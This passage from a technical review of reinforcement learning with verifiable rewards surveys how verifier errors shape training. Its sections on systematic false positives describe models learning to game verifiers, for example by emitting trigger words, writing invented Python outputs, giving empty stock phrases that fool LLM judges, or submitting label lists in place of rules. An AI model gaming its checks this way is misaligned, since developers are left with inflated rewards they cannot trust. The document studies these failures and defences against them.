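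Flipping each rollout's reward separately can instead create differences in reward between equally correct rollouts. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are right. A correct verifier gives them equal rewards, so the policy doesn't change. The same is true if all eight rewards flip together. But if each reward has its own 10% chance of flipping, 57% of such groups will have mixed rewards, and a lone rejected rollout will get an advantage of −2.65. These false differences average out over many groups, but they make each update noisier. False differences also become more common as the policy improves, because more of its groups are entirely right.

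Plesner and colleagues also varied the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen3 8B, with three to six runs per setting. Late in training, the average reward was within 1 point of the clean runs at every rate they tested up to 20%, 2 points below at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. The margins are wide. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues say the results don't establish a general threshold for tolerable noise, a more modest conclusion than their title suggests. They also found almost no loss at 30% in a check on graduate-level science questions, but used one run per setting.

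The other comparison used model judges, which predicted whether each program would pass its tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. This result was much worse than with any of the 10% random flips, and it looks more like the effect of systematic errors that a policy can learn to exploit. However, each judge was used in only one run, and the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

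El Mansouri and colleagues found larger losses from random errors. They trained with a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, flipped the reward of each response separately, and measured final accuracy with correct verdicts.

| Model | Test set | Correct verdicts | FPR 10%, FNR 20% (J = 0.7) | FPR 30%, FNR 40% (J = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
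| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

These losses don't refute "rate, not fate", because the runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty. Some of the damage may come from the training set-up. Gupta and Joshi note that the runs left out clipping, which limits how much one GRPO update can gain from changing a rollout's probability. Restoring it in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points. Even if noise only slows learning, a developer with a fixed budget can end up with a worse model.

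The differences between models are harder to explain. At J = 0.3, Qwen3-4B lost more than half its accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing. The two had nearly the same accuracy with correct verdicts, so neither J nor reasoning ability, at least as measured by that accuracy, can fully determine how well a model tolerates errors.

### Wrong labels

A wrong answer key produces the same wrong verdicts every time a prompt comes up, so random flips are a poor model of it. Zhu and Kang (2026) studied this kind of error in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems labelled with wrong answers the model itself had produced. Earlier work had used the same set of labels, but Zhu and Kang first removed the ones that were correct.

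A model trained with every label wrong scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained with correct labels, and about as low as one rewarded for any response that contained a boxed answer. Averaged over five test sets, the loss in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. The model trained only on wrong labels still beat the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem, but it scored up to 6.1 points lower when each had several.

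The equation for random errors helps explain why wrong labels are harmful. On a prompt with a wrong label, the false-negative rate is 100%, and the false-positive rate is above zero because some wrong answers match the label. J is therefore negative on that prompt, even if its average over the dataset is high. Random flips at the same overall rate would leave J positive on every prompt.

Labels taken from the model's own mistakes make this worse, because they reward wrong answers the model already gives often. In Zhu and Kang's runs, the average reward during training was 149% higher with wrong labels than with correct ones, and the model's outputs became less varied.

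Human labelling errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 database-query tasks from BIRD, a Text2SQL dataset, and corrected the 372 that had errors. Five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate after training on the corrected version than on the original. An algorithm designed to compensate for random errors did not reliably eliminate this difference.

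So "an imperfect verifier is good enough" and "noisy data is destructive" can both be true because, as Gupta and Joshi point out, the first claim concerns random flips and the second concerns wrong labels that follow the model's own errors. The results also differ less than the two titles suggest. Making 10% of labels wrong lowered scores by 1.5 points, which is within Plesner and colleagues' margins of error for random flips. Most of the damage in Zhu and Kang's experiments occurred at much higher error rates, though the BIRD sample really did have a high rate of wrong labels.

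*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) seems to contradict Zhu and Kang. It replaced correct labels with the model's most common wrong answer out of 96 attempts. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the labels were wrong, whereas Llama models earned high rewards in training but generalised poorly. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of baseline, since Zhu and Kang's model also improved on its starting point, but by less than it did with correct labels. Some of the 2026 paper's wrong labels may also have been right, because an answer counted as wrong if the verifier rejected it, and Zhu and Kang had found many right answers among labels that earlier work had marked wrong.

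### Why random rewards sometimes help

If rewards are completely random, J is zero and the policy shouldn't improve. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that Shao and colleagues, in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

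The derivation by Rad and colleagues shows that random rewards carry no information about which responses are right. This doesn't strictly rule out improvement, but any improvement must have another source. There are three main proposals for what that source is.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a word's probability. Suppose the limit is a 20% relative change. A word that the model would choose 1% of the time reaches the limit at 1.2%, and any further upward push has no effect. A word with a probability of 90% would reach the limit only at 108%, which is impossible, so clipping never restrains its rise. Random pushes up and down can therefore add up to favor what the model already tends to do. Qwen already tends to work through mathematics in the style of computer code, which may help it. Rad and colleagues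 leave clipping out of their equation because its effect is negligible when updates are small, but updates may not be small in practice.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues for a second explanation, contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. On a test set that Qwen couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. If the model has partly memorised the answers, almost any training that makes it respond in the right format could lead it to produce them.

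The third explanation is that strong models improve because they can already do the task. Gupta and Joshi report that Chen and colleagues (2026) found the clipping effect too small to carry a learning signal, and saw gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that both models it tested improved with random rewards on two types of logic task that suited their existing abilities. It argues that this fit between model and task matters more than contamination alone. Lv and colleagues' results with phrase rewards are also consistent with this explanation, although they too measured the effect on MATH-500 with a Qwen model.

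Contamination probably explains much of the original result, because the gains were largest on an old test set that Qwen seems to have memorised and mostly disappeared on a new one. It doesn't explain the gains in other model families well. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so they don't show how much each cause contributes, and Gupta and Joshi treat the question as open. Random rewards don't dependably improve a model. At J = 0, Rad and colleagues measured a gain of only 0.6 points in programming, and Lv and colleagues' training failed.

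## When a model can learn to trigger false positives

Unlike random errors, systematic false positives can become more frequent during training, because each mistaken reward reinforces whatever triggered it. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, and its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps.

Training also reinforces correct solutions. Whether the model improves depends largely on whether these become more likely faster than the wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

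### When wrong solutions gain on right ones

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when the wrong share of accepted responses grows. They divide responses into right ones (G), wrong ones that the verifier accepts (H) and rejected ones (N), and assume that the verifier accepts every right response. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong, which is one minus precision. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the three groups' log-probabilities, that is, the directions in which a change to the model's parameters raises each one fastest. The log-odds of an accepted response being wrong then change at the rate

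d/dt log(P(H) / P(G)) = p(1 − p) · [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q·‖s_H − s_G‖²]

The wrong share grows whenever the sum in square brackets is positive.

Moya and colleagues call q·‖s_H − s_G‖² the hack bias, where q is the share of rewards that goes to wrong responses. These responses pull each update towards themselves in proportion to q. The hack bias is never negative, and for given gradients it increases with q, so growth in q can lead to further growth.

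They call (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) the correctness-to-hack leakage. The leakage is positive when the change that favours right responses over rejected ones also favours accepted wrong responses over right ones. This could happen, for example, if learning the required answer format helped the wrong responses more than the right ones. Negative leakage works against the hack bias and can outweigh it.

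Accuracy can rise even as the wrong share grows, if the verifier also accepts many more responses. It falls only when p·dq/dt is greater than (1 − q)·dp/dt, meaning that the shift towards wrong responses removes more right responses than the rise in acceptance adds. The equation describes an idealised average update at a single moment. The gradients change during training, so the wrong share can grow at one stage and shrink at another.

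The simplest case has one prompt, one response in each group and a separate parameter for each response. The leakage is then −1 and ‖s_H − s_G‖² is 2, so the sum in brackets is 2q − 1. The wrong response gains on the right one only if it starts out more likely.

Suppose the policy starts with a 30% chance of giving the right response, a 10% chance of giving the accepted wrong one, and a 60% chance of giving the rejected one. The right response comes up three times as often as the accepted wrong one, so training reinforces it three times as strongly. If the policy follows the equation until it gives the rejected response only 1% of the time, the wrong share of accepted responses falls from 25% to about 4%. If the starting chances of the two accepted responses are swapped, the wrong share rises from 75% to about 96%. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*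 (2026) proves a similar result for a mixture of fixed policies: when two of them earn the same top reward, the one with the larger starting weight keeps growing relative to the other.

This advantage for the larger group comes from gradient training, not from the reward itself. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) point out in *Wrong the Same Way* that it disappears in the policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty. That policy multiplies the reference model's probability by the same factor for every accepted response to a prompt, so the share of accepted responses that are wrong is the same as in the reference model. Real training takes a limited number of gradient steps, often with a weak penalty or none, and can end up far from that policy.

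### How shared parameters change the result

A language model uses the same parameters for all its responses, so reinforcing one response changes the probability of others. Moya and colleagues studied this in a contextual bandit, a simple problem in which the policy gives one response to a prompt and receives one reward. Their bandit had 8 prompts with 48 possible responses each, and the policy used the same four parameters for every prompt. The verifier accepted two-thirds of responses at the start.

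| Starting wrong share | Hack bias | Leakage | Sum | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | −1 | −0.6 | Rises |
| 30% | 1.2 | −1 | +0.2 | Rises, then falls |
| 50% | 2.0 | −1 | +1.0 | Falls |

With these gradients, the wrong share grows if it starts above 25%, whereas the threshold is 50% when every response has its own parameter. At a starting share of 30%, the wrong responses take over even though right responses initially outnumber accepted wrong ones by more than two to one. A small neural network showed the same three patterns.

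The features of the rejected responses also affect whether accuracy rises or falls. Moya and colleagues kept the starting share at 30% and changed only those features. Accuracy rose briefly and then began to fall when leakage was +1, but it rose throughout when leakage was −3. The verifier started with a false-positive rate of 37.5% and a Youden's J of 0.625 in every case, so no one could have predicted the direction from either number.

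They also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace six digits according to a table of rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the 12-digit answer, and each prompt contained a wrong answer that ended in the right two digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, up from 69.5%, while accuracy fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern, and the decline was not visible in the verifier's rewards. But the setup favoured wrong answers, because the model had practised copying them before GRPO and they already made up 56% of accepted responses. The experiment shows that accuracy can collapse within 320 rollouts, but it doesn't test whether wrong answers can become the majority of accepted responses when they start as a minority.

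Li and colleagues studied how prompts affect each other. They trained a tiny transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, each with 100 possible answers. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer, so it always accepted the same share of the possible wrong answers. They varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer.

At the start of training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted responses. When the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and the model's accuracy reached 97.4%. When the verifier accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share ended at an average of 16.0%, with accuracy at 84.0%. Accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes the model more likely to give it on the others, and rejecting it makes the model less likely to do so. When Li and colleagues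 gave every problem its own parameters, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference.

The increase to 16.0% is less certain than the difference between the two conditions. Final shares in the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median of 11%, slightly below the starting share. At the next higher learning rate, the wrong share rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average. Widely accepted wrong answers did better than narrowly accepted ones at every learning rate where training converged, but whether their share rose or fell overall depended on the learning rate.

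### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments on errors that a policy can learn to trigger. Their task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with a variant of GRPO for up to 500 steps, using 64 new questions per step and four rollouts per question. They introduced errors into a perfect verifier, mostly one kind at a time.

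They describe three ways in which training with a flawed verifier can differ from training with a perfect one. In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly but reaches a similar level. In a plateau, it rises and then settles at a lower level. In a collapse, it eventually falls, sometimes almost to zero.

Some of the planted false positives were random. Others were given to any answer within a set distance of the right one, or to any response that contained a certain word. The table shows accuracy on 500 new questions, averaged over 16 attempts at each.

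| Wrong answers the verifier accepts | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal learning |
| A random 20% | 84.0% | 89.7% | Delay |
| A random 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Within 10% of the right answer | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Within 100% of the right answer | 66.9% | 50.8% | Plateau |
| Responses containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
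| Responses containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% | |

Even the delays reduced performance within 500 steps. OLMo finished 6 points lower when the verifier accepted half of its wrong answers at random. Egashira and colleagues also tested systematic false negatives, which mostly caused delays.

The plateaus occurred because the verifier came to accept almost every rollout, which left the policy with little to learn from. With "Certainly", the model learned to open with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. With "python", it learned to write what looked like Python code, followed by an invented output. This behaviour, rather than the word itself, caused the harm. The model wasn't running any code, so the number was usually wrong, but it earned the same reward as a correct calculation.

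At its plateaus, Qwen seems to have lost more reliability than ability. After training with the "Certainly" error, it solved 90.0% of questions at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after training with a perfect verifier. OLMo lost more, solving 82.6% compared with 96.2%. Part of the rise to a plateau may come from greater consistency rather than better arithmetic, because the untrained Qwen model scored 53.3% when it sampled its answers less randomly.

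The three outcomes appeared again in repeated runs and with two other training algorithms. Egashira and colleagues also found them in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model trained for 250 steps, so they aren't limited to small models. But all the evidence comes from one arithmetic task with errors the researchers designed, and most of it comes from the two smaller models. Real verifiers can have several errors at once, and their triggers may be harder to find than a single word. Adding a rule that rejected a common answer format changed little, but this was only one combination of errors.

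### What predicts the outcome

To explain why "Certainly" and "python" had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues introduced the conditional advantage. They calculate the advantage each response would have under a perfect verifier, then average it over the responses that contain the trigger:

C(t) = (1 / |S_t|) · Σ A*(yᵢ), summed over the responses yᵢ in S_t

Here S_t is the set of responses that contain trigger t, and A*(yᵢ) is the advantage of response yᵢ under the perfect verifier. Suppose two of the four responses in a group are right, so the right ones have advantages of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If a trigger appears in both right responses and one wrong one, its conditional advantage in that group is (1 + 1 − 1) / 3 = +0.33. A positive value means that responses with the trigger are right more often than average.

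They tested the idea on 51 three-word phrases, each of which appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's responses before training. Of these, 29 had a positive conditional advantage and 22 had a negative one. They trained a separate model for each phrase, using a verifier that accepted every response containing it. Four examples show the pattern.

| Phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
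|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

A phrase with a positive conditional advantage tends to cause a plateau even if it is fairly rare at first, because training on correct solutions also spreads the phrase until the verifier accepts nearly every response. A frequent phrase with a negative conditional advantage causes a collapse. When the phrase was "reason step by", which came from the prompt, the model learned to repeat the prompt and never gave an answer. A rarer phrase with a negative conditional advantage usually does little harm, because correct solutions seldom contain it and become common faster than it does.

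The two factors correspond roughly to the terms in Moya and colleagues' equation. A trigger's starting frequency affects how many accepted responses are wrong, and its conditional advantage, like leakage, reflects whether learning to solve the task also spreads the trigger. Gupta and Joshi say that the loss in accuracy follows the product of the two factors. Egashira and colleagues give no such formula, and the four examples don't fit one. The product is positive for "add the first" and negative for "let me verify", yet the model trained with "add the first" ended up less accurate.

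Other experiments show that triggers much rarer than a phrase in 5% of responses can spread. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model earned a bonus for using a planted word in a story. A word that started in 7.81% of responses reached half of them after 11 steps, and one that started in 0.31% took 45. A word that started in 0.16% had reached 47.7% by step 100, when training stopped. These words probably didn't die out because the bonus made a response with the word earn more than an equally good one without it. Egashira and colleagues' verifier, in contrast, gave a triggered response the same reward as a right answer.

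Prime Intellect's results also suggest that hacking spreads more slowly when the model can still gain reward by improving at the task. In a writing task with formal constraints and a different planted word, hacking took over after 38 steps when the task was almost impossible, and after 77 steps when the model could improve steadily.

How often a model hacks at the start therefore helps predict later hacking, but isn't enough by itself. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found that only two of eight models learned to exploit a loophole through reinforcement learning alone. In small models first trained on examples that included some cheating, a higher share of cheating generally led to earlier hacking. But across 325 coding runs, *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that a model that hacked more often at the start did not always reach the halfway point sooner.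 The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem all changed the timing, which also varied between runs with identical settings.

### Why error rates and J miss the danger

A verifier that makes fewer errors at the start of training can do more damage. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted answers within a set distance of the right one and halved its range, so that it accepted errors only above the right answer or only below it. This one-sided verifier accepted only some of the wrong answers that the original accepted, so it started with a lower false-positive rate and a higher J, but the models trained with it ended up worse, especially OLMo.

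The likely reason is that one-sided errors push the policy in a consistent direction. Suppose the right answer is 100. If the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, a policy that aims for the middle of the accepted range still aims at 100. If it accepts only 100 to 110, the middle is 105, and the policy is rewarded more reliably for guessing too high. The false-positive rate eventually approached 100% with both kinds of verifier, so the final rate didn't distinguish them either.

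J fails even more clearly with the "python" error. That verifier never rejected a right answer, so its J was one minus its false-positive rate and could not fall below zero. The theory for random errors therefore predicts that the average update would never make the model worse, yet accuracy fell almost to zero. J averages over all wrong responses, so it doesn't reflect that one kind always earns the full reward while the others earn nothing.

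This also explains why making a trigger less reliable can help so much. When "python" triggered a mistaken reward only 80% of the time, learning was much slower, but accuracy no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned almost normally. A wrong response containing the trigger then received half the average reward of a correct one, so correct solutions had a clear advantage.

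A trigger can also be hard to exploit because the policy can't easily produce it. When the verifier accepted wrong responses of a certain length, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and training was only delayed. The rate rose to around 50% for some wider length ranges, and lengths close to the model's usual length did the most harm.

The same verifier can have different effects on different models. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python", so it learned normally despite that error. But it collapsed with most of the verifiers that accepted nearby answers, although those verifiers had only caused the base models to plateau. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them provided little training signal for improvement.

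The number of verifier errors is also a poor guide to which ones to fix. In Li and colleagues' multiplication task, corrections that removed the same number of verifier errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart. Corrections helped more when they targeted mistakes that the model repeated across many problems.

### Alternating with a perfect verifier

Longer training can't be relied on to overcome these errors, so Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional use of a perfect verifier could. With the errors that had caused plateaus, using it for one step in every 10 turned most of the plateau into a delay. With "python", using it for one step in 10 only slowed the collapse, but using it every second step prevented it.

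In most cases the model kept producing the trigger, and the flawed verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 100%. But the model learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. Once the flawed verifier accepted every rollout, the model learned nothing from its steps, while the perfect verifier's steps continued to reward right answers. "Certainly" fits easily into a correct solution. Combining "python" with correct reasoning is harder, because the flawed verifier reinforces invented outputs between the perfect verifier's steps. Preventing collapse with "python" required the perfect verifier on half of all training steps, which would cancel much of the saving from using a cheaper verifier.

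## Wrong solutions that were rewarded in practice

Egashira and colleagues deliberately added errors to their verifiers. In training runs where the verifier's errors were unplanned, outcomes have ranged from complete collapse to no measurable harm. The outcome seems to depend heavily on whether the verifier rewards the same kind of wrong response on many different prompts.

### A judge that accepted empty responses

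*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed by accident. The verifier was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large general-purpose model that compared each response with a reference answer. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words), because the policy had learned to write only a stock phrase that introduces a solution. The verifier consistently accepted these responses even though they contained no answer, so the reward stayed high while true accuracy must have been close to zero.

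Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten short responses with no content, using questions from five test sets in mathematics and general reasoning. All of these responses are wrong, so the share a judge accepts is its false-positive rate for them. The table compares this rate with the judge's accuracy on the 2,000 human-labelled solutions in *VerifyBench*.

| Judge | Accuracy on labelled solutions | Empty responses accepted, on average | Worst case (one response, one test set) |
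|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

A verifier's accuracy on ordinary solutions barely predicts how often it will accept non-solutions such as empty responses. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are equally accurate on *VerifyBench*, but Qwen accepts more than four times as many empty responses. Labelled test sets consist of real attempts at a problem, while a policy in training can also produce responses that make no attempt.

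The collapse is unsurprising given that Qwen2.5-72B accepted the most effective of the ten responses on 71% to 91% of questions, depending on the test set. A policy that solved half of its problems would probably have received more reward by giving that response every time. Because the same response works on nearly every prompt, each mistaken reward makes the policy more likely to give it on other prompts too.

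A larger judge isn't reliably safer. Among Qwen2.5 judges from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the 7 and 14 billion models combined good agreement with GPT-4o and fairly low false-positive rates, but the rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts sometimes produced far more false positives. On GSM8K, it raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's average false-positive rate from 12.8% to 87.6%.

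Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped a great deal in mathematics, where the 72-billion-parameter judge's average on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to zero. This suggests that the judge had partly been checking the reference answer against the question instead of the response. The effect was uneven on the two general reasoning test sets, where the average fell from 51.4% to 4.9% on one but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on the other. Zhao and colleagues caution that judges outside mathematics often need to see the question.

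Zhao and colleagues trained Master-RM-7B, the last judge in the table, to fix this weakness. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 160,000 judged responses plus 20,000 that they had cut off after the first sentence and labelled wrong. It resisted all ten test responses, none of which appeared in the added data, and lost no accuracy on ordinary solutions. But ten fixed responses are a much easier test than a policy that keeps searching for responses the verifier wrongly accepts, and Huang and colleagues saw a policy exploit a verifier that had been fine-tuned for judging.

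### Rubrics with a weak judge and a strong one

A judge that grades with a rubric can make a mistake on any criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge considered met. They ran each training twice and changed only the judge, using GPT-4o-mini in one run and the more accurate and more expensive GPT-OSS-120B in the other.

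To check whether the rewards were deserved, three frontier models from different companies applied the same rubrics to the same responses. At checkpoints 25 training steps apart, the share of criteria that all three models rejected was calculated among those the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority before training | 82.9% medical, 75.8% science | 92.1% in both |
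| New credit that the whole panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no trend |
| New credit that the whole panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no trend |
| HealthBench score, medical runs | Peak of 0.293 at step 200, then a decline | 0.316 at the end, still rising |

With the weak judge, training reward rose sharply in both subjects, while the panel's reward improved much less and then levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy had lost a quarter of its step-200 gain by step 450, but the training reward did not reflect this decline. With the strong judge, the training and panel rewards stayed close together.

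The rising share of rejected credit is harder to interpret than the HealthBench decline. Once a policy stops improving, few of the newly credited criteria reflect real progress, so the judge's ordinary mistakes make up a larger share of them. Some of the rise could therefore occur without the policy getting any better at exploiting the judge. In the medical runs, the rejected share started at about the same level and rose by about as much for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

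The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often: they credited a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them, credited a claim that the response only implied, or accepted a statement that was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

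A better judge also can't correct for a bad rubric. Even after training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, models given the rubric preferred the trained policy to the original one, while models judging without the rubric preferred the original. The trained policy's responses were more complete, but less factually correct, less relevant and less concise. Most of the gains were on criteria that reward a response for including something. No criterion in these datasets had a negative weight, so a policy could earn credit by adding claims, and often lost nothing if some of them were false.

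This doesn't necessarily conflict with the rising HealthBench score, because HealthBench also uses rubrics and may reward the same completeness. However, the link between longer answers and lower quality is only a correlation, and judges without a rubric have their own biases.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect trouble without an outside judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those responses became without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without seeing it. In all four runs, the measure closely tracked the panel's reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the weak judge, the training reward was still at or near its maximum when training ended. The measure can't detect a bad rubric, however, because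 it only measures how well the policy has learned to do what the rubric asks.

### Passing the check without the skill

A verifier can apply its test correctly and still reward a wrong solution. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studied tasks in which a model has to find the logical rule behind a set of labelled examples. The verifier checked only whether the submitted rule gave each example the right label. A list of the examples with their labels also passes this check, but it can't be used to label new examples. Models trained by RLVR systematically stopped looking for rules and submitted such lists instead.

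Listing labels works on every problem of this type, so a policy that discovers it on one prompt can use it on all the others. It may also be easier than finding the rule, especially on hard problems, where genuine attempts are rarely rewarded.

Some policies learn to cheat before reinforcement learning starts. Developers often begin by fine-tuning a model on another model's solutions, and Khalifa and colleagues showed that cheating in such data can carry over into reinforcement learning. If a developer uses the same verifier to select these solutions and to train the policy, any loophole in it can let cheating into the data and then lead the verifier to reward the policy for copying it.

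### Leaky tests that did little harm

The best-controlled experiment with natural errors found almost no damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 problems from MBPP. The verifier used the original tests, about three per problem, in one set of runs and about 105 different tests per problem from EvalPlus in the other. Each set had five runs of 400 steps, with the same random seeds and settings. Zhang registered the main analyses and the threshold for a meaningful difference before collecting the data.

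The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. But on new problems, the models trained with the larger EvalPlus test suite scored only 0.2 points higher than those trained with the original tests, with a 90% interval from −0.4 to +0.7. Zhang had set 1.5 points as the smallest loss that would matter. Two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta, also stayed within that limit. The final scores for all the models came from the EvalPlus tests, which should, if anything, have favoured the models trained on them.

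These errors were systematic, since a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, but they didn't become more common during training. The share of false positives was at its long-run level within the first few steps, then stayed flat for two of the models and fell for the third. Doubling the length of training made no difference. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and these looked like honest attempts. In the largest group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different.

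The most likely explanation is that each gap in the tests helped with only one problem. A program that mishandles an unusual input may pass the three tests for its own problem, but learning to write it doesn't help the policy pass the tests for another. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in multiplication, where accepted wrong answers became less common if each was accepted on only one problem. The wrong programs were also nearly right, so learning to write them overlaps heavily with learning to write correct ones. Their shared features probably had a positive conditional advantage, in Egashira and colleagues' terms.

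Zhang's result applies to short problems, models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a few hundred training steps. A stronger model might find a weakness that many test suites share. Also, on new problems whose original tests were weak, the Qwen model improved less when it had trained with the original tests. But Zhang found this only in an exploratory analysis, and the other two models didn't clearly show the same effect.

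To predict where false rewards would occur, Zhang also sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the EvalPlus ones. This count predicted how much wrong code would be rewarded on each problem during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (0.79 after controlling for difficulty). The share of false positives was 44 percentage points higher on the problems flagged as leaky than on the others. The audit takes little compute, but it needs a stronger test suite for comparison and doesn't predict whether the rewarded errors will do any harm.

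A program could fail the stronger suite without being wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs from the Qwen runs that failed the EvalPlus tests, and confirmed that 48% contained real mistakes (95% interval 36% to 61%). The shares for the other two models were 45% and 63%. Some of the remaining failures came from quirks in the EvalPlus tests. Replacing the original tests therefore made the training reward a more accurate measure of progress, but it hardly improved the models.

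### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A final-answer check gives the same reward to a proof, a lucky guess, and a solution with two mistakes that cancel out, as long as the final answer is right. Once every response in a group has the right answer, the policy gets no training signal to correct any remaining faulty reasoning.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such a check still favours sound reasoning on average. Their main assumption is that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Call these two probabilities α and β, and let c be the share of responses with sound reasoning. The average reward is then cα + (1 − c)β. Subtracting it from α and from β, and dividing by the standard deviation σ, gives the average advantages in a large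 group:

sound reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −c(α − β) / σ

Suppose 30% of responses reason soundly and 90% of these reach the right answer, compared with 20% of the rest. The average reward is 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Sound responses get an average advantage of +1.00 and unsound ones −0.43, so sound reasoning becomes more common even though a third of the rewarded responses are unsound.

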